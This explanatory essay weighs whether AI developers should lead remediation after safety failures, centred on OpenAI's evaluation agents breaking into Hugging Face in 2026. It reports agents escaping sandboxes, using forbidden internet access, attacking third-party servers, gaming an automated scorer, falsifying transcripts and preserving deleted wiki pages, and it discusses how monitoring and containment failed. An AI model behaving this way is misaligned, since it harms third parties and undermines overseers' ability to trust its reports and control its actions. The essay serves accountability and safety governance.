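# Should an AI developer lead its own remediation after a serious safety failure?

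## What does remediation involve, and who could lead it?

Remediation after a failure means stopping the harm, finding and repairing its cause, compensating the people harmed and checking that the repair works. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails, most of this work falls by default to the responsible developer, meaning the company whose system caused the failure, whether or not it was legally at fault. Suppose a developer's AI agents have broken into another firm's computers. The developer's engineers built the agents, hold the logs and have the best chance of finding the fault. They and their executives also have the most to lose from a full account of what happened, which may bring lawsuits, drive away customers or delay the next product.

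The choice of who should lead remediation became a practical one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into text, code or a decision. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A sandbox is a computing environment that developers isolate from the internet and their other systems so they can run such tests safely.

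### What counts as a serious safety failure

A safety failure is serious if an AI system causes substantial harm to people, property or another organisation's systems, or if only luck or one last safeguard prevents such harm. Serious failures also include loss-of-control incidents, in which a system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time.

Remediation should be defined to cover unreleased systems as well as released ones, because serious failures can happen before release. Early response plans mostly assumed that the system would already be on sale. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was written for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It focused on dangers in released models that testing had missed, or that appeared once users found ways to get more out of a model. But testing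 itself can do damage. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that a Claude model under test had three times reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For instance, a model might try to sabotage the training of its successor.

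Near misses belong in the definition because the next attempt may succeed. According to OpenAI, on 8 May 2026 an agent in a training run tried and failed to trick an internal server into fetching material from the internet. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded with the same type of attack.

The lower limit of a serious failure is harder to set. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. On those facts the cases fall below the line, even though some involved US government websites and Anthropic briefed the White House. But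 Anthropic graded the cases itself, and whoever grades an incident also has a large say in whether anyone outside the company gets involved. A developer can therefore shape the whole response before it has properly begun.

### Six tasks

The first step is containment, which means stopping ongoing harm by cutting network access, revoking passwords or shutting a model down. O'Brien and colleagues also list milder measures, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone can query a model, or switching off one capability. Minutes can matter, and usually only the company that operates the model can switch it off, although victims can secure their own systems.

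Investigation means establishing what happened and why. The technical questions are what the agents did and what led them to do it. The management questions are why the company's safeguards failed to stop them, who saw the warnings, and what those people decided. The two sets are easy to confuse, and an investigator can answer the technical questions thoroughly without examining management.

Repair means changing the model, the software around it or the company's procedures so that the failure does not recur. Compensation means making up for the losses of the people harmed. Plans written for developers can easily omit compensation. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the last stage of their response process lists repairing the model, restoring service, reviewing what happened and applying the lessons, but does not mention compensation.

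Verification means testing whether the repair works, ideally by trying hard to reproduce the failure. The remaining task is to decide whether to resume. Whoever decides has to consider the test results and also weigh the downsides of waiting against the chance that the tests missed something. All of these steps can happen within days. OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July 2026, added new protections that day and the next, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents began getting around the controls again on 8 July.

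Different parties can lead different remediation tasks. In an invented case, a developer's scheduling agent, on trial at a hospital, starts cancelling appointments because that improves its waiting-time figures. The hospital's IT staff disconnect it within the hour. A public safety investigator, with access to the developer's logs, works out why the agent did it. The developer's engineers retrain the agent, and a court orders payments to patients whose treatment was delayed. A university laboratory then spends a month trying to provoke the behaviour again, and the health regulator reads the results and decides when the trial may restart. The developer leads one of these six tasks. It might reasonably have led two or three, but the failure did not require one party to lead them all.

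### From the company alone to a receiver

Outsiders can take part on very different terms. The arrangements below are ordered by how much control the company loses. Details vary by country and contract, and the entries for monitors and trustees follow usual American practice.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who can give orders | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
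| Company alone | Management | The company | Its own staff | Management | The company, as it chooses, apart from any reports the law requires |
| Company with hired advisers | Management or its lawyers | The company | Staff, and advisers as far as the company lets them | Management | The company; advisers need its consent |
| Invited outside reviewer | The company, by invitation | The company or the reviewer's own funders | The reviewer sees what the company agrees to show | Management | The reviewer, often after the company has had a chance to redact |
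| Imposed monitor | Prosecutors, a regulator or a court | The company | The monitor, under the terms of the settlement or order | Management, though the authority can punish a breach | The monitor reports to the authority, usually in confidence |
| Outsider with restart approval | A law or a regulator | Taxpayers, industry fees or the company | The outsider, who can withhold approval until satisfied | Management, except that it cannot restart alone | The outsider, under its own disclosure rules |
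| Receiver or trustee | A court, or an official or regulator with legal power to do so | The company's assets | The receiver or trustee, who controls the records | The receiver or trustee, under supervision | The receiver or trustee, largely through court filings |

A company working alone can still be candid. Anthropic voluntarily reviewed its test records after OpenAI's disclosure and published the break-ins it found. But readers cannot tell what the search missed or what the company decided to leave out.

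Hired advisers bring expertise and some independence from the people who made the mistake. OpenAI, for example, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and others to validate key findings and help identify changes to its technology and procedures. But the client still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

An outside reviewer is an independent person or body that examines and reports but cannot give the company orders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to get through the material.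 The original plan gave the three researchers two days on the premises, but they had six because OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, though the researchers were free to describe the general terms of the engagement. The company's own investigation and its planned remediation were out of scope, so the reviewers did only part of the technical half of one of the six tasks.

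Publication rights varied between two other METR projects that autumn, a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic and an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research and development there. Neither project followed a particular failure, but a reviewer brought in after one would have to negotiate the same terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto its publication altogether but redacted nothing. Anthropic then announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its results, and that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the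 right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up rival developers. Readers therefore lost more information under the agreement that looks more generous, although they were told that evidence had been removed.

An invited reviewer cannot force the company to cooperate, and the company can narrow the next invitation or not send one. Wijk and colleagues knew while drafting that they might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents. They write that this affected judgement calls about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

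A corporate monitor is an outsider who checks and reports on a company's reforms while management stays in charge. The company does not have to invite the monitor, who is usually placed there under a settlement. In the United States the settlement is often a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back or drop charges if the company pays, reforms and keeps the terms. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets the current policy of the Justice Department's Criminal Division on when to impose a monitor and how to select and oversee one. Its most notable changes include limits on cost and a requirement that the company, monitor and prosecutors meet regularly, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025). Other offices have their own procedures.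 In antitrust cases, prosecutors may choose the monitor themselves or recommend a candidate to the court or its probation office, according to *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025).

Monitors can recommend changes but cannot order them. If managers ignore a recommendation, though, prosecutors may declare the agreement broken and revive the charges. Managers who ignore an invited reviewer do not face that risk.

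Restart approval is an outside authority's power to decide when a halted activity may resume. The authority need not run any part of the company, and it may see less of the company's daily work than a monitor does. O'Brien and colleagues use the COVID-19 vaccine trials as an example. When a participant fell ill, the doctor running the study had to tell the company, which had to tell the US Food and Drug Administration and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more tests, and regulators could accept the recommendation or ask for more information. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

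O'Brien and colleagues admit the process can be cumbersome. They suspect that pausing an AI system would sometimes have far smaller downsides and larger benefits than pausing a vaccine. This seems more likely for an internal evaluation, which has no customers waiting on it, than for a model that millions of people use at work.

At the far end of the range, the managers lose control. A receiver is a person whom a court or regulator appoints to run all or part of an organisation in place of its managers. A bankruptcy trustee is an independent person who takes over a company's property and business from its managers. National Law Review's *Federal Equity Receiverships* points out that bankruptcy often leaves the managers in place as a "debtor in possession", whereas a receiver displaces them. A trustee works under the Bankruptcy Code, while a receiver's authority comes mainly from the court's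 general powers and the wording of the order, so a judge has some freedom to fit the job to the case. NAFER's *Judges' Corner*, a guide from an American association of receivers, describes the receiver as an agent of the court who often holds the same powers as a board of directors and can manage the business, protect its assets during an investigation and sell property.

The company pays for all this. If its assets run short, National Law Review warns, creditors may have to cover the bill. After an AI failure, those creditors could include the people it harmed. Receivership may also be poorly suited to fixing a model. Joseph Grekin, a lawyer cited in a separate National Law Review article, describes it as a way to preserve value while the parties resolve a dispute. Finding the flaw in a model is a different job, and a receiver would probably have to ask the developer's own engineers to do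 it.

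## What happened when OpenAI led its own response to the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to see what the models could do at full strength. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal research model, which it had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. Agents running the internal model did most of what followed.

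Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its 26 August technical report that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages on an internal server and to reach the internet through it. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

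OpenAI tried to fix the problem twice. The first attempt came a few days before the intrusion, when hardly anyone outside the company knew anything was wrong, so it better shows what a developer does without outside scrutiny. The second came after the intrusion, with hired experts, invited reviewers and considerable press attention.

### The first repair

Agents had been writing files to the internal server since at least 20 April. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, agents used account credentials that other people had left exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the two events, which came from unrelated research work. Still, anyone who had followed up the May observations would have had a fair chance of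 learning that agents could get out of their restricted environment and were using Hugging Face.

A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, and they kept using them for another week, until their traffic knocked the server out late on 4 July.

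An alert on 5 July led responders to an account the agents had created for themselves and to other signs of a takeover. This time the responders took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. They closed the security hole that had let the agents become administrators, limited what agents could ask the server to do, and told JFrog, which makes the software. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached a public website. The repair had held for just under 47 hours, and the evaluations were not running for at least the first 22 of those.

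The engineers closed the hole they knew about, but the agents got out through other flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known of. Software always has some unknown flaws. OpenAI had repaired a server, but the fault lay at least partly in the model. The research model had done some of its training during the weeks when it had access to the message board and the internet, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded it for similar tricks. Rebuilding the server happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had made a new one about sixteen hours after getting back online.

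OpenAI attributes the narrow repair to the leaders handling the July outage, who it says either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had described it fairly exactly. This knowledge did not reach the people deciding what to fix. The technical report also describes no test, before the real evaluations restarted, in which agents were set on the rebuilt server to see whether they could escape. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but that is weak evidence that the repair worked.

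OpenAI seems slightly unsure how harshly to judge itself. Its technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary for general readers published the same day, says they "should have".

### Who discovered the intrusion

The agents had been back on the internet for more than three days when they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, early on 11 July. Within 13 hours of first running code on a Hugging Face machine, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers, and nobody at OpenAI noticed.

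Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. By the time of the disclosure, its staff had fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials. They had also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. They knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose model was behind it.

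To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyze more than 17,000 logged events with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines. It contained the damage on its side and worked out most of what had happened without help from OpenAI, which did not yet know it was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had accessed its data.

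OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had got back onto the internet. It was for strange activity inside OpenAI's network, which the agents had targeted after Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Over the five and a half hours in between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services and took over a research cluster.

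The accounts of who discovered what differ slightly. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), the first public admission, described how OpenAI's models had got into Hugging Face's servers and said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally", though it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. The technical report is more careful. It acknowledges that nothing in the 19 July alert pointed to Hugging Face at first. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had therefore found the activity on its own systems,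 Hugging Face several days earlier, and connecting the two required evidence from both.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made that connection and told the public the next day, 21 July, before it understood much of what had happened. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

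Switching everything off took longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it. The next day it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which people had used only lightly.

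### How the tasks fell out

OpenAI and Hugging Face each contained the damage on their own systems. OpenAI led the main investigation, working with outside lawyers and with experts, including CrowdStrike, that it hired to assist those lawyers. American companies often hire investigators this way, partly because it can help them withhold the findings from people who sue them. The technical report does not specify which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any. OpenAI also handled the repairs, except that JFrog patched its own product and Hugging Face patched its own service.

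None of OpenAI's accounts from July and August mentions paying for anyone's losses. OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to a programme that lets trusted defenders use its models for security work with fewer restrictions, which must have been welcome after the trouble with the filters. It also contributed to Hugging Face's own review of the incident. There were other candidates for compensation, because the agents had also used an account on an unnamed storage service and broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

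OpenAI tested its own repairs and decided, one workload at a time, when research could resume. It says these decisions had independent oversight from the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. OpenAI also says staff regularly briefed the committee on the new controls and their effect on the pace of research. Below the committee, an internal group of safety leaders advises management. The committee may well be independent of the managers who made the mistakes in June and July, but it is still part of the organisation, and the technical report does not describe what it asked for, refused or changed.

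### What the reviewers could see

The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI did not pay, came closest to providing an outside view. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, at the end of July and in early and mid-August. They worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The period OpenAI had set ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later.

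In July OpenAI had said that the agents were after the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents already had the hidden text that would have earned them a pass, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had got it. This difference affects what the developer needs to fix. If agents are stealing answers, a developer can hide the answers better, but agents that will attack a third party's servers to study how they are scored have learned something worse in training. OpenAI's August summary describes the agents' focus on the scorer at some length, and its technical report drew in part on the outside review.

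The reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part, although the agents recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and wrong. Some had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications of this kind, which is a problem for any investigation that relies on transcripts, whoever leads it.

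Six days was a short time to review a case this size. The reviewers had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Until the third visit, they thought the name of a leading agent was the name of a phase in its project. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the reviewers paraphrased others. They state that any other removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the text.

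The larger gap is in what the review covered. The review's terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and repair plan, the earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published and did not check its claims. They examined what the agents did, but it was left to OpenAI alone to examine why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July.

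The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains "essentially no verbatim model reasoning, nor any OpenAI employee reasoning". The missing model reasoning matters less because OpenAI's shorter summary and the outside review both quote the models freely. But a reader of all three documents can follow an agent's thinking almost hour by hour and still not know what the people in charge were thinking when they restarted the evaluations.

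Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise "an excellent precedent" because OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still running, handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered questions during an unusually busy period. Their account mentions no law that required this. They acknowledge that their wish to keep developers willing to cooperate "impacted judgment calls we made". The precedent looks good for learning how the agents behaved, but it is much weaker for judging the company, and the next developer could follow it exactly while keeping every management decision off limits.

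### The second repair, as of August

OpenAI's plan has four parts: security, monitoring, alignment (training models to do what people intend) and incident response. The technical report lists most of the security, monitoring and incident response measures under "Changes made", but describes many of them as under way or planned. The table sorts the measures by whether OpenAI described them as already in force on 26 August.

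| Part of the plan | In force by 26 August | Under way or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Rules and technical controls that keep high-risk work off the internet; a requirement to run high-risk code in isolated virtual machines | Tighter limits across the rest of the research network; tools to halt evaluations anywhere in the company; continuous automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences |
| Monitoring | Automated reading of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so; alerts that reach staff day and night | The same monitoring for every workload that uses tools; automatic shutdown when staff do not answer an alert |
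| Alignment | Some methods already in development before July, now in wider use | Rewards for stopping when a task is broken; training to distrust instructions from unknown agents; set points at which staff must step in during training |
| Incident response | A rule that staff pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Levels of severity that trigger escalation; a list of teams that must respond; clear authority to stop a run or approve its restart |

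The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful of these. On 27 June the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the activity unless someone can show that the alert is false. However, OpenAI must first classify the alert as severe, and the staff on duty still have to judge whether the evidence shows it is false.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this sort of behaviour, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

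The promise in the last row is the most relevant to who should lead. If in late August OpenAI still had to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work and approving restarts, those rights were presumably unclear when the evaluations restarted on 7 July.

The company did make real sacrifices. It paused some of its most advanced training, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Mowshowitz quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a two-week pause in training Astra, the company's next model, and said "I think it is a good time to slow down." The intrusion was only one reason. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reports that OpenAI had also concluded that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules, which it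 was rewriting. It is hard to know how long the company would have paused for the intrusion alone.

### What came out in the autumn

On 28 July OpenAI told the public that it knew of nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. It mentioned a small number of other cases, including four accounts on four services, but the number of cases later grew.

The first addition came from outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, who published a report on 4 September about DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they had found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The site's administrator had tried to remove the posts in June. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German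 Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, and one agent then made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ".

Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a traditional security incident, because it affected the security of OpenAI and others, and had disclosed it quickly. It described the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways nobody intended, and said it had no settled practice for disclosing such cases. It promised to publish one within weeks.

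OpenAI's own findings contradict the distinction. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI updated through September, says the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later came to see that misaligned models had driven it. So the two incidents had much the same cause, and OpenAI's initial label determined which one the public heard about. That label may also explain some of the omissions in the August documents, because the technical report covers "the Hugging Face incident" and OpenAI itself had decided what that incident included.

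On 9 September, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more affected sites. Meanwhile, OpenAI was searching its records month by month, working backwards from July. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by 25 September the company had notified dozens of third parties and found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. OpenAI had got the hosts to remove most of the images. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the number of organisations notified at more than 100 and the amount of data to search at about 50 petabytes. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) dates the count of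 organisations to 26 September.

These figures are not directly comparable with July's because they include what OpenAI calls "agent spam", posts that clutter or alter a website without breaking into it. Hugging Face remained the worst case the company had found. The figures give reasons both for and against OpenAI leading its own response. Only OpenAI could have searched 50 petabytes of its own records, and much of what is now public came from that search. But outsiders working from public traces found the wiki first, and OpenAI told the public about it only after they and Reuters had done so.

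OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, reports progress on containment. It describes training and testing environments with no connection to the internet, and a large exercise in which OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to keep apart. These behaviours are close to those that started the trouble in May, but this time OpenAI was looking for them, using a test that was missing on 6 July.

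OpenAI resumed work the same day. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had restarted both the training it had paused and the internal use of its most advanced models. On 18 November it said that monitoring now covered all internal uses involving tools, a goal of the August plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded from the events of July that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves. OpenAI reports having done much of what it promised on containment and monitoring. The company itself designed the tests, ran them, judged the results and approved the restart.

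## Why might the responsible developer be the best or the worst party to fix the failure?

Supporters of letting a developer lead its own remediation mostly cite its ability to fix the failure, while critics mostly question its motives. Both points can apply to the same company, as they did to OpenAI. Anthropic's review of its own tests is a useful comparison.

### Knowledge and speed

A developer can move quickly once it starts looking. Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests that day after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. In the most serious one, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company it was supposed to attack, found a real company with a matching web address,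 and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic tried to contact all three victims on 27 July and had reached two of them by the time it published its findings on 30 July.

An outside team would have needed weeks to get started. On 30 July Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR. By 9 September, when Anthropic published a longer analysis, it had signed an agreement that gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend. That is too slow for containment, but it may be fast enough for checking a repair or deciding whether to resume.

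Outsiders also depend on insiders to explain the data they receive. The first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues came from a keyword search for signs of the intrusion. They didn't get a larger, overlapping set of 1,196 until their last visit, and OpenAI had picked those with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data.

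None of this knowledge has to stay inside the company, though. According to the news site The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough outside investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Anthropic has gone some way towards this. In October it gave a six-member METR team employee-like access, company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Such a team still needs the company's engineers to answer its questions. The developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to keep those engineers working on the problem, but a much weaker reason to leave their managers in charge.

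The company also has to use what it knows. The earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions happened in April, but nobody there noticed until staff searched about three months later and found all three within a day. Anthropic admits that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped, and that both it and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, could have read the records more thoroughly.

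### Lawsuits, money and rivals

A developer that has to pay for the damage its systems do has a financial reason to find the cause and repair it properly. Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect the threat of a big judgment or settlement to make AI companies more careful. They also value courts' ability to judge each case on its merits when regulators have not kept up with the technology.

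But this depends on how well lawsuits work. Victims have to trace the harm to a particular developer. Most claims settle, and those that don't can take years. A company also can't pay more than it has, so the fear of damages does little to prevent harm large enough to bankrupt it. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore see tort law as a supplement to regulation.

Sometimes the victim does not sue. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI instead, which was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company in that position has recovered its losses privately.

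Liability can also make a company less candid. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that American courts would hold AI developers strictly liable under current law, so long as judges think the technology benefits society. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Without it, victims have to prove negligence, and some of the best evidence is an internal document showing that someone saw a warning and carried on. A frank internal investigation will produce many such documents. More than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face intrusion.

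Mandatory reporting does not fully solve this, because a company that never searches for incidents has nothing to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can be very expensive.

Lawmakers could change the incentives somewhat. Slabe proposes a criminal offence that would require prosecutors to show that a company's AI system had caused harm above some threshold. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions, which would give developers a strong reason to keep good safety records. The offence would do less to encourage candour after a failure, because a company that had ignored warnings would still want to hide them.

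So far, developers have been more open than fear of legal consequences would lead us to expect. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Meta made a similar disclosure in August, after one of its models hacked a real company during a safety test. However, both companies came forward after OpenAI had taken most of the bad publicity, and OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had gone to the police. We also cannot count the companies that searched and said nothing, or that decided not to search.

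Competition adds to the pressure on managers. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's carelessness could weaken its rivals' reasons to be careful. A manager deciding whether a repair is good enough has to weigh an uncertain risk to strangers against a fairly certain loss of ground to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in July, but stopping an internal test is easier than stopping a product with millions of users.

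An outside authority with the power to approve a restart would not feel this pressure in the same way. But if it stopped one company while the others carried on, it might mostly punish that company for admitting its failure and discourage others from admitting theirs.

### Do managers cling to their own mistakes?

Someone at OpenAI approved restarting the evaluations on 7 July. If that person also led the investigation, they would have to decide whether their own judgement had been reasonable. Psychologists call the danger here escalation of commitment, a tendency to put more into a chosen course of action when objective evidence suggests that staying with it is unwise (Kelly and Milkman, *Escalation of Commitment*). Doering (2018) explains that researchers consider this an error because people seem to be acting on a sense of personal responsibility.

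Much of the early evidence came from laboratory experiments and case studies. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, looked for the effect in real banks. When a borrower gets into trouble, a bank's managers must decide whether to set money aside for the expected loss and, eventually, whether to write the loan off. Either step means admitting that the loan went wrong. If people cling to their own decisions, the managers who were in charge when the bank made the loan should be slower to take these steps than their successors.

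Staw and colleagues followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted both larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs. The result fits the theory, and it comes from people handling real money in their own jobs.

The main weakness is that the banks did not replace managers at random. Bad loans can cause departures as well as result from them. In *Credit and Punishment*, Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017) tracked nearly 1,500 corporate bankers between 1994 and 2014 and found that they were more likely to leave their bank after one of their borrowers defaulted, went bankrupt or was downgraded. The California study covered different bankers, but the same thing could have happened there. Checking which event came first helps only partly, because a board may know that loans are going bad and push a manager out well before the losses appear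 in the accounts.

New managers also have reasons to announce losses. If they write off a lot of loans in their first year, their predecessor gets the blame and later years look better. So faster write-offs do not prove that the new managers were more honest or valued the loans more accurately. A new head of safety at an AI company could similarly exaggerate their predecessor's faults.

Even taken at face value, the result supports changing the decision-maker, which is a more modest step than bringing in an outsider. The new bank managers still worked for the bank, but on this theory they could judge the loans differently because they had not made the original decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this remedy in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who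 made the first one. A developer could do this by having a different executive lead the investigation. That would deal with the first executive's pride, but the new one would still worry about lawsuits and rivals. Bankruptcy is a harsher test because courts can replace the managers altogether.

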